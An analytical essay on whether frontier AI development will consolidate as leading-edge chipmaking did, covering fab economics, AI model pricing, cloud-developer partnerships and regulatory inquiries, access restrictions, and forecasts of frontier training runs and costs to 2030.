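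GlobalFoundries had already absorbed AMD's fabs and those of Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor. On 27 August 2018 it too gave up the leading edge and put its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely. GlobalFoundries (2018) attributed the decision to weak demand. It said fewer customers were moving to the newest generation because most wanted to get more out of each one after paying so much to design for it. The announcement also quoted an analyst who welcomed an end to "the burden of investing at the leading edge". Companies have good reason to present a retreat as a strategy, but weak demand and the burden of investment are both plausible explanations, because with fewer customers, each would have had to cover more of the development cost. UMC also stopped its 7 nm work that year.

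### How rising costs removed companies

Thompson and Spanuth explain the exits by comparing two growth rates. Chipmakers' fixed costs, including the cost of developing each process, rose about 13% a year, while the chip market grew about 5% a year. A company therefore had to spend more of its revenue on fixed costs every year unless it took over the customers of rivals that left. In an equally divided market, a fall from 25 companies to four raises each survivor's share from 4% to 25%, or by 14% a year, which exceeds the gap between the two growth rates.

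The number of companies fell further than those growth rates imply. Under the simple entry formula from economic theory, a market growing 5% a year with fixed costs growing 13% supports about 7% fewer companies each year. Over 13 years, that would reduce 25 companies to about ten. On this rough estimate, rising costs account for about 15 of the 21 exits. The advantages of volume, learning and loyal customers probably explain much of the rest.

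Volume matters because a fab costs almost as much half empty as full. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process 600,000 wafers a year and the owner wants the money back in five years. The fab adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer if it is full and $13,300 if it is half full. The owner also has to commit the money years before knowing how much customers will order.

More orders also help a company improve its process. Making a wafer takes between 400 and 1,400 steps, and engineers find many faults in the process only by running wafers through it. The busiest manufacturer therefore tends to be the first to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. If a wafer costs $15,000 and holds 300 chips, each working chip costs $100 at a yield of 50% and $62.50 at 80%.

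Customers then had good reasons to choose the leader and stay with it. *The Semiconductor Value Chain* (Kleinhans and Baisakova, 2020) explains that a designer has to pick a manufacturer's process very early. Moving a chip from Samsung's 7 nm process to TSMC's means redesigning almost all of it, which takes years for the most advanced chips. Designing a 5 nm chip cost more than $540 million in 2020, so trying an unproven fab was a large financial risk.

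As a result, TSMC could charge more. In 2019 it was the only pure-play foundry offering 7 nm. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports that TSMC's revenue per wafer was 13% higher than in 2014, and that no other pure-play foundry's had risen. TSMC put much of its income into the next generation. *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the law and economics research centre ICLE, puts its capital spending at 30–50% of revenue since 2009.

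Some companies tried to share the cost instead. Chip History describes how IBM, GlobalFoundries, Samsung and STMicroelectronics worked together on new processes. Of those four, only Samsung is still at the leading edge.

### Why TSMC's model won

TSMC began in 1987 to make chips only for other companies. It pooled orders from designers such as Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, whose demand rose and fell at different times. This let it fill fabs that few of them could have filled alone. ICLE adds that standard design software let these customers adapt their chips to TSMC's process without learning its proprietary details.

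The model also depended on a growing customer base. Fabless companies, which design chips without owning a fab, received 7.6% of the industry's revenue in 2000 and about a third in 2020. Smartphones brought them, and therefore TSMC, very large orders. Companies that made only their own chips had to rely on their own sales to fill their fabs.

Intel was one of the few large enough to do so, and it still lost its lead. In 2011 it introduced a new type of transistor three years before the foundries. It then tried to design a 10 nm process for both its own processors and outside customers, and delivered it in 2019, more than two years late. TSMC had shipped its equivalent in 2018. ICLE cites such reversals to argue that every node starts a new contest in which companies that fell behind can recover. This is true of companies that kept investing, but Texas Instruments, AMD, IBM, UMC and GlobalFoundries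 have not returned to the leading edge.

### Attempts to catch up, with and without state money

Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies still competing to make the most advanced processors and other logic chips. TSMC made well over 85% of the most advanced chips in 2022. Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore*, a blog post responding to an article from May 2026, says customers must choose between high prices and scarce capacity at TSMC, possible late delivery at Intel, and yield problems at Samsung. Tom's Hardware has described Intel's foundry business as losing billions of dollars a quarter without a major outside customer, though that may have changed. The American government now owns part of Intel.

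Japan's Rapidus, a government-backed company founded in 2022, is trying to enter directly at 2 nm. Japan has set aside ¥2 trillion to cover up to half of companies' investment in chip factories, equipment and materials. But Rapidus has to learn all at once what its rivals learned over many generations of chips, and it needs customers willing to risk an expensive chip design on a new factory.

The Chinese state raised its stake in SMIC, China's largest foundry, from 15% to 45% between 2014 and 2018. SMIC began 14 nm production in 2019, more than four years after TSMC. It has since made 7 nm-class chips for Huawei, although export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print circuits on wafers.

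Governments helped create two of the three remaining leaders. Taiwanese research institutes acquired manufacturing technology from the American company RCA and the Dutch company Philips and passed it to UMC and TSMC. In South Korea, Samsung, LG and Hyundai invested about $4 billion in chips between 1983 and 1989, including $350 million in cheap credit arranged by the state. Yeung and colleagues attribute the later success of TSMC and Samsung mainly to their own investment and innovation.

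Similar support failed elsewhere. Singapore founded Chartered in the same year as TSMC and gave it state funding and foreign technology, but the country had few chip designers to supply it with orders. Chartered made heavy losses between 1998 and 2008, and the state sold it in 2009. In Wuhan, China, three businessmen with no chip experience founded HSMC with local government money. The company spent more than $2 billion and never produced a chip. IAPS's *Introduction to AI Chip Making in China* reports that China's main state chip fund has suffered to some extent from corruption and waste. GlobalFoundries also had a state owner, Abu Dhabi's investment company Mubadala, when it abandoned 7 nm.

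Public money has helped companies enter the industry and survive some way behind the leaders, but it has not kept a company that lacked experience and customers at the leading edge. The sums also look smaller next to private spending. The United States promised its chip industry $52 billion in 2022, about what TSMC and Samsung together were expected to spend each year.

### Where AI resembles chipmaking

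Frontier AI also gets more expensive with each generation, but much faster than chip manufacturing does. The cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by 2.4 to 3.5 each year, while the price of a fab takes more than eight years to multiply by 2.4. But chipmakers were in trouble because their costs outgrew their market, and this has not clearly happened in AI. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending, though it may have taken some of that revenue from rivals. If AI revenue levels off while costs keep multiplying, developers could face the chipmakers' problem within a year or two instead of a decade.

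Both industries also depend on scarce know-how. Kleinhans and Baisakova doubted that a newcomer, even with more than $15 billion, could run a leading-edge fab without specialised knowledge, close ties to suppliers and committed customers. Meta had a milder version of this problem after Llama 4. The current AI leaders could also face delays, as Intel did at 10 nm despite years of experience and a large budget.

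Both industries also reward scale, because a company with more customers can spread its fixed costs more thinly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A file of model weights can be downloaded and is close to a finished product, while a chip design is useless without a fab that can make it, and a competitor can't match TSMC's yields just by copying a file.

AI methods also spread more easily than chipmaking methods. Chipmakers have licensed technology to one another, but Taiwan's institutes often received obsolete technology, and a modern process depends on hundreds of steps working together in a particular fab. In AI, a follower can learn much of what it needs from papers and from staff who previously worked for other developers. SMIC reached 14 nm four years after TSMC, while open-weight models have mostly trailed closed ones by two to ten months.

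Factories for old chip technology remain expensive to build. In 2021 SMIC announced a $2.4 billion fab for 28 nm chips, using a process that was about ten years old. In the meek models calculation, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about fifteenfold in two years. A chipmaker that drops out for two generations must therefore spend more to return, whereas an AI developer can cheaply rebuild the capability it missed and pay full price only for the newest generation.

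AI customers are also easier to win back than chip customers. Switching to another company's model may require new instructions and testing, but rarely years of redesign. Customers, and the revenue that funds the next generation, are therefore less likely to stay with the leader than they were in chip manufacturing.

AI developers can rent their most expensive equipment. Epoch AI estimates that chips and computing time make up 54–62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which it has a breakdown. Because they can rent it, developers are more like fabless companies than like TSMC, and the number of fabless companies grew while manufacturing consolidated. About 250 started in Silicon Valley alone between 1985 and 1994.

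Renting is less useful when capacity runs short. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that shortages were forcing AI companies to choose between limiting customers' use, raising prices, cutting research and training smaller models. A newcomer without a long-term contract would be worse off than those companies.

Part of this shortage comes from concentration in the chip industry. On Akimitsu's scale, where 10,000 means a single supplier, advanced packaging for AI chips scores 8,100 and the most advanced lithography scores 10,000. The five large American AI developers score about 2,220 when measured by computing power. All of them depend on the same few suppliers, directly or through cloud companies, so a bottleneck at those suppliers raises everyone's costs. It would reduce the number of developers only if some could secure chips and others could not.

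### The companies that kept making older chips

Manufacturers that left the leading edge usually stayed in the industry. *Too cheap to matter* (2026) explains that developing a node costs several billion dollars, so manufacturers keep using it for as long as possible, and most older generations are still in production. Gartner estimates cited by Semiconductor Engineering put foundry revenue from processes between 16 and 65 nm at $35 billion in 2020, or 46% of the total. UMC makes over 90% of one type of display chip at 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. Even older processes, between 90 and 180 nm, remain popular for power-management chips, according to the OECD.

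Many customers had little reason to move to smaller process nodes. Communications of the ACM quotes the management scholar Willy Shih on reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling somewhere below 22 or 14 nm. Older fabs could sometimes even raise their prices. During the 2021 shortage, foundries were about to do so for the third time in less than a year.

An AI company that stopped at last year's model would be in a weaker position than UMC. A carmaker that needs a 28 nm chip has to buy it from a company with a suitable fab, and the same chip may still be the right one ten years later. But a customer who is content with last year's AI can download an open-weight model or pay for a newer small one that is better and cheaper. A closer equivalent to UMC would be a company that keeps training inexpensive models for particular jobs, or one that adapts and hosts other developers' models.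 To charge more than the cost of computing, it would need to offer something that free weights don't provide, such as private data or software that fits a customer's existing systems. Many such companies could prosper without increasing the number of frontier developers.

### How much one industry can show

Chipmaking shows that rising fixed costs can help reduce a large field to three companies in about 15 years, even while sales grow and governments pay to prevent it. This may not be the usual result, since people choose chipmaking for the comparison partly because it consolidated, and an industry whose costs rose while its field stayed large would attract less attention. The timing is also a poor guide to AI, because chipmakers had been competing for decades before most of them gave up, while frontier AI has had several strong rivals only since 2024.

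Even in chipmaking, the trends did not hold for long. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that at existing growth rates the leading edge would have room for only one manufacturer by 2026 to 2032, which they meant as a sign that the trends could not continue. Industry revenue grew from $343 billion in 2016 to $570 billion in 2022, or about 9% a year instead of 5%, and the time between full generations stretched from 18 months to 30 or more. Both changes made it easier to recover the cost of a fab. AI developers could get similar relief if their revenue keeps growing quickly or if they wait longer between large training runs, but waiting is risky for any developer whose rivals don't.

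## Prices, contracts and official inquiries into competition

TSMC could charge more for each wafer once most of its rivals had stopped making the most advanced chips. Frontier AI also has few suppliers, so customers may already pay more than they would if there were more suppliers, and newcomers may get worse terms. Prices show little sign of harm to customers who want a fixed level of capability, but there is more cause for concern about newcomers that have to rent chips and customers who can't get the strongest models at any price.

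### Cheaper AI on more expensive chips

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports a quality-adjusted price index for language models, in which a model that improves at the same price counts as cheaper. The index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall is much steeper, probably because it tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, while the OECD's index covers the whole market. The number of language-model developers rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. Eight developers now offer the best model available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier. A model usually holds such a position for only a few months.

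Prices of the best models are harder to summarise. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* sorts models by price and finds that prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle group. It finds almost no trend among models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens. The sorting partly explains this, because a model that sells for less than $5 falls outside the expensive group however good it is. Following the leading models over time avoids this problem.

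| Leading model | Date | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | $60 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | $15 |
| o3 | April 2025 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 |

The first four prices come from the same study, and the last is inferred from Willison's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs half as much. On these figures, the list price of a leading model has fallen by about a third each year. Developers also sell more expensive versions, such as o1-pro at $150, so the table does not show the highest prices on offer.

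A customer's bill can rise even when the price per token falls. The OECD notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a chatbot. If a question to GPT-4 took 1,000 tokens at $30 per million, it would cost 3 cents. An agent that used 2 million tokens at $4 per million would cost $8. The larger bill is not evidence of overcharging, because the customer gets far more work for it. But a small firm may still be unable to afford it.

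Some evidence suggests that leading developers charge well above their running costs until a rival catches up. DeepSeek-R1 came out at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell a reasoning model at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That is plausible, but OpenAI also needed some margin to pay for discovering that such a model was possible, which DeepSeek did not have to do. OpenAI then launched o3 at $10 per million input tokens, so R1's low price had a limited effect on the next generation.

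Meanwhile, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026. This can happen while AI gets cheaper, because the cost of a task depends on both the rent and the amount of chip time it takes:

cost of a task ≈ chip-hours needed × rent per chip-hour

*The Price of Progress* estimates that better methods cut the chip time needed for a task to roughly a third each year. If chip rents rose by 30% over the same year, the task would cost 1.3 ÷ 3, or 43%, of what it did before. Chips have contributed little to the fall in prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes all of the reduction in running costs to better software and model designs.

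Developers of a new top model often use these savings for a larger model or longer reasoning. Chip time per task may then stay the same or rise, and higher chip rents add to the cost. Cheaper AI also attracts more users, which raises demand for chips and pushes rents up further.

The rent increase hurts newcomers most. A company that could rent a year's computing for $1 billion now needs $1.3 billion for the same amount, while rivals with long contracts may still pay the old price. The OECD says companies that own their data centres are also better placed to cope with higher energy costs and tighter lending. A chip shortage is enough to explain the rent increase, so the increase does not show that the leading companies have tried to keep anyone out.

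### What cloud companies get from their partners

Companies could also use contracts to exclude newcomers more deliberately. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), combines the companies' internal documents with dollar amounts from press reports and company announcements.

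| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

Developers' commitments to spend with their investors return much of the invested money to those investors, which FTC staff call circular spending. Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. In effect, a cloud company supplies computing power and receives a stake in the developer. One cloud company noted that it risked little, because it could use the equipment itself or rent it to someone else if its partner ran out of money.

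Some investors also received a share of revenue, and their influence varied. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. At least one contract required a developer to offer models on its partner's cloud that were as good as those it sold directly, so the developer could not launch a new model on its own service first.

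The terms on computing power matter more to a rival developer. Partners received discounts, some much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. The FTC did not study other private deals, so it could not tell whether outsiders got similar discounts. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. One company wrote internally that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead.

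The cloud companies also build their own models, and the partnerships gave them information that other competitors lacked. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Some partners placed engineers in each other's companies.

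Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the report showed how such deals can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key resources. But the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, wrote in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* that the report contained nothing disturbing. The FTC's staff listed access to computing power and talent, the cost of switching cloud provider, and sensitive information as areas to watch, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The FTC sent its orders only to the five partners, so the documents could hardly show whether a smaller developer had asked for chips and failed to get them.

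Later events partly ease the concern about lock-in. OpenAI and Anthropic now each rent computing power from several suppliers, and Google reportedly promised so many chips to Anthropic, a rival, that it left itself short. But the two developers were already the industry's most sought-after customers, so their bargaining power is little evidence of what an unknown start-up could obtain.

### The British decision and what followed

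The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA decided that it did not, finding that Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to actual control. Neowin's *Microsoft-OpenAI partnership passes UK regulatory scrutiny* notes that Microsoft, despite its investment, could neither vote nor appoint a director.

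The CMA's decision to close its investigation into the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership left open whether the partnership harms competition. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes the regulator's warning that a lack of jurisdiction does not mean there are no competition concerns. Those concerns included cloud computing, office software and AI models. The inquiry took 15 months, and according to the law firm note Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, the companies changed important parts of the partnership during that time. Merger law therefore has trouble with a deal that gives an investor influence, information and a large share of a developer's spending, but not control.

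Neither inquiry ordered a company to change its contracts. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI themselves negotiated an end to the restriction on Microsoft pursuing human-level AI alone, which made Microsoft a possible new competitor. The United States has kept its stricter merger guidelines from 2023, but ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of tougher enforcement, doubts in *Antitrust Undone* (2026) that officials' hostility to large companies has had much effect beyond that. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority released report on competition in the AI agents sector* (2026) describes a national authority's July study of AI agents, which examines the conduct of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others.

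### Customers who cannot buy the best model

The clearest disadvantage for some customers so far has been lack of access rather than higher prices. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected companies. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* describes security start-ups and allied governments looking for their names on Anthropic's list and finding a small group of American corporations. A start-up that sells security software is at a disadvantage if its largest competitors have a better model, even when the developer has good safety reasons for restricting access.

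Leicht expects such limits to spread and argues that scarce computing power will make them worse. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, so it wants every customer it can get. An AI developer must find chips for each new user and may have to take them from someone else. A large foreign market therefore has less bargaining power with AI developers than it had with Microsoft. Falling costs make last year's capability cheap but do not solve the problem, because the newest capability remains scarce.

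Scarcity alone would normally raise prices and leave the model with whoever pays most. To cut off a whole country, a developer or a government must also refuse to sell to it. According to Leicht, developers might refuse because they worry about misuse, theft of model weights and distillation by foreign rivals. The US government might give American companies first claim on computing power, or use access to AI as leverage in trade talks. A new model could then go first to American security agencies, next to trusted companies, and to everyone else months later. Leicht suggests that countries outside the United States could protect themselves by offering cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access.

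The forecast depends more on American policy than on the supply of chips, and so far the limits on access have been partial. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public two months after announcing Mythos, although Artificial Analysis soon listed it as unavailable. Countries without access could use open-weight models, though these trail the best public models by months. That gap might grow if leading developers limited access to prevent distillation. The gap could matter a great deal in cyber security, where an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's model misses.

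### Four possible AI markets

Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that nobody yet knows what kind of market AI will become. The analysis defines four scenarios by combining high or low levels of two factors, the capital a competitive model will require and the extent to which customers will treat models as interchangeable, or commoditised. The signs in the last column are inferences from these definitions.

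| Scenario | Capital needed | Interchangeable models? | Who gains most | Signs that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Low | Yes | Companies that build and distribute applications | New developers match the leaders on small budgets, and the best models sell for little more than running costs |
| Brent Crude AI | High | Yes | Owners of computing infrastructure | A few very rich developers sell similar models at similar prices, and customers switch freely |
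| Specialized Frontiers | Low | No | Companies with private data and expertise in one industry | Different developers lead in law, medicine or engineering and charge extra there |
| Big AI | High | No | The leading AI developers | The lag behind the leaders grows, and customers keep paying much more for the best model |

Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. But Gahntz finds that only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading developers' very high valuations, because only there can those developers expect the profits of a small, protected group.

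Reaching the frontier takes a lot of capital, so Generic AI and Specialized Frontiers describe the present poorly. Choosing between the others is harder. Anthropic's revenue rose in the months after Kimi K3's release, which suggests that many customers still want the best model, as in Big AI. But the lead changes often and prices are falling, which looks more like Brent Crude AI. Such a market may not last, because prices close to running costs leave developers no money for the next training run. A chip shortage could keep prices up for a while, as an oil shortage does. Otherwise, developers need income from another business or continued support from investors.

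### What a financial bust would do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Many American railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems.

If lenders and investors lost confidence in AI, Google and Meta could fall back on advertising revenue, but a developer whose main income comes from AI would still have to pay for the computing power it had promised to rent. It might then have to sell itself, and its cloud partner would be an obvious buyer because it already owns shares in it, supplies its chips and knows its finances. In some respects, the partner might not even need to buy the developer. The FTC report quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying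 in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work.

A crash could also make entry cheaper. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares AI with the telecoms bust that followed the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets at low prices. If these buyers rented the chips to anyone, a new developer could train a model for far less. The opportunity would be short, though. Fibre cables stay useful for decades, but a chip that loses 28% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, is worth 37% of its original price after three years.

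*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, doubts that the benefits would spread as they did after earlier booms, because the companies that own the infrastructure can take so much of the value. It describes open-weight models as a possible exception, since they would survive the failure of the companies that made them. But they would preserve only the capability that existed at the time of the crash, and somebody would still have to pay for the next generation.

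The large companies might not be strong buyers either. Meta's free cash flow was already negative in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose money on their stakes in failing partners. They could also rely least on renting unused equipment to others in a general bust, when every data centre operator is looking for customers. Wheeler's warning is most convincing for a moderate downturn, in which investors abandon the specialist developers but the rest of the technology industry stays profitable.

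### Comparing the remedies

Merger control is the most direct response to the danger Wheeler describes. Tennessee's attorney general, Skrmetti, and his co-author Frazier argue that American regulators are too passive about AI acquisitions and risk repeating the history of social media, when a few large companies bought promising rivals. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) goes further and proposes undoing the cross-shareholdings between technology companies before a crash, so that one failure would not bring down the others. This would also reduce the influence that fell outside the British merger rules. But some of those investments paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power, so banning similar deals could leave the next challenger without funds. Blocking a sale during a bust would also do little for competition if the company would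 otherwise close.

Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers carry less risk. Gahntz recommends interoperability, so that products from different companies work together, and lower costs for moving between cloud providers, because both would help in most of the four scenarios. These measures would protect customers and small developers from lock-in, but they would not fund a frontier training run.

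*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) makes a related proposal about companies that build applications on someone else's model. It would bar Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from unjustly giving competitors a worse price, speed or quality of service. This could prevent a developer from using its model to take over neighbouring markets. Regulators would need to distinguish unfair treatment from legitimate security restrictions like those on Mythos, which might be difficult when the excluded companies also compete with the developer.

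Public computing power could help researchers and smaller companies, but the funding is usually far too small for frontier development. Beijing's city government commits 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year to computing subsidies. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on computing roughly every three hours.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled when such subsidies benefit consumers. Their model has one AI provider serving two competing companies, which fine-tune its model with their own data and sell the results. Subsidies help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Qian and colleagues expect subsidies to become more useful as computing gets cheaper, so the rise in chip rents in 2026 may have delayed this. Policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing and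 data preparation costs are high, because lower prices also reduce the companies' incentive to invest in quality. Policies that strengthen competition on quality help consumers in every case. Since the model assumes a single AI provider, it can't predict how these policies would affect the number of frontier developers.

Governments could in principle regulate AI prices, as they often do for natural monopolies such as water networks, but the case for doing so now is weak. Roodman estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability already falls about 13-fold a year, so a cap could be out of date within months. A cap on the newest models would hold prices down, but it would also reduce the margin that pays for research and could leave the market with fewer developers.

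Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, favors leaving the market alone and rejects the view that large companies stifle innovation. Falling prices and repeated changes in which company leads support that position where customers are concerned, but they are much weaker support for ignoring mergers, because a merger is hard to undo if competition later fades. The OECD warns that early intervention may discourage innovation, while late intervention may come after a few companies have become entrenched.

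## Forecasts of how many developers can afford frontier training by 2030

A merger between frontier developers does lasting harm to competition only if newcomers can't afford to replace the company that disappears. That will depend on the cost of frontier training at the end of the decade. The best-known forecasts count AI models instead of developers, so they don't directly estimate how many developers could afford it. Their largest numbers also count all models above a fixed threshold of training compute, and that threshold will be far below the frontier by 2030.

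### Models above a fixed amount of compute

Governments want these counts because some rules apply above a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and an American framework from January 2025 used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's total AI computing, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models, and 30% from 2027 onward, then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and works down to smaller ones. It presents a middle scenario that continues past trends and two plausible extremes.

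| Forecast | What it counts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | New models in 2028 within a factor of ten of the largest run | 7 | 15 | 35 |
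| Epoch AI | New models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The two forecasts for the start of 2027 are close, at 24 and about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

Counts of models above a fixed compute threshold rise because computing gets cheaper. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $170 million in 2024. If the computation that a dollar buys keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same run will cost about $35 million in 2028. It will also be small compared with the largest runs by then. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach about 5×10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, or 5,000 times the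 10^26 threshold. Two hundred models above 10^26 FLOP would show that many organisations can afford runs of a size that used to be at the frontier.

### Models close to the largest run

Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 over the whole period from 2025 to 2028. The middle figure hardly moves, but this stability comes mostly from one assumption. They have to choose what share of all training compute the largest run will use, and they pick values mostly between 5% and 50%, centred on about 16%. In their data, models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of training compute. If the sizes of those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses 39% as much compute as the largest, so:

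number of models ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

If the largest run took half of all training compute, the forecast would be about five models, and at 5% it would be about 46. The forecast therefore depends on how concentrated frontier training will be, which is what readers would want it to predict. Kumar and Manning lean towards a less concentrated field because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale, and they name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. By September 2026, xAI, since renamed, was the only one of the three among the top seven developers on Artificial Analysis's index.

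From 2020 to 2023, the yearly number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11, which shows no clear trend. These counts fall within the equations' 90% ranges, but the equations were fitted to data that include those years.

Epoch AI also found only a weak trend of 11% growth a year since 2010. Its low scenario, with three models near the frontier, assumes that disappointing progress leaves just one or two developers willing to keep investing at that level. The high scenario, with 56 models, assumes that AI is very profitable and that investment spreads widely.

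### From models to developers

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 released or announced models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, so 33 is close to what they expected for mid-2025. Only two of the listed models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had a numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of the year. Eight others, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate, so the shortfall may not be real. The list is too early to test the forecasts for 2026 and later.

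The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Six models, including Grok-3, had numerical estimates within a factor of ten of Grok-3's. They came from five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One of Meta's entries, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training.

If each frontier developer releases two or three models a year that are close in scale to the largest training run, Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models would come from about five to eight developers, and Epoch AI's 11 models would come from four to six. Both ranges are close to the number of developers near the frontier today.

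Compute is also an imperfect guide to which developers matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute was just below the European threshold, so a count based on that threshold would exclude it but include a less efficient model that performed worse.

### What one run might cost

Costs may limit the number of developers more tightly than these trends suggest. Matsuoka projected in July 2026 that a frontier run would rise from about $1.5 billion that year to $18 billion or $38 billion in 2030. In both cases the compute in the run grows 2.5 times a year. The lower figure assumes that the cost of each FLOP falls by 25% a year, and the higher one that a memory-chip shortage limits the fall to 10%:

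$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)^4 ≈ $18 billion

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)^4 ≈ $38 billion

The assumption about compute matters more than the one about memory. If compute instead kept growing about fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, a run would cost about $300 billion in 2030, even if the cost per unit of compute fell by 25% a year.

Bengio and colleagues' figure of $500 million for a current run gives a lower starting point. If the cost grows 2.4 times a year, it multiplies by 33 in four years and reaches $16.6 billion. It reaches $8 billion if it only doubles each year, as the record has since GPT-4, and $75 billion if it grows 3.5 times a year.

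In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, buying the hardware for the largest training run costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. By Cottier and colleagues' amortised measure, a 100-day run would cost about 9% of that, or $2.6 billion, $18 billion and $88 billion. The $18 billion figure is very close to Matsuoka's lower one, but this is partly coincidence, because the two assume different growth in compute and include different costs.

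### Who could pay

A developer must also pay for research beyond the final training run. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Dividing a run's cost by those shares gives a rough annual research compute bill for a developer that completes one large run a year. Kumar and Manning assume that training released models takes a much larger share, 30% of all AI computing in 2028. At that share, a $16.6 billion run would mean a total compute bill of only $55 billion, including the cost of serving customers.

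These bills can be compared with what companies had available in 2026:

- Meta expected to invest $135–145 billion. Gerut's forecast for the whole technology industry leaves about $650 billion more, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft probably account for most of it.
- Google also announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).
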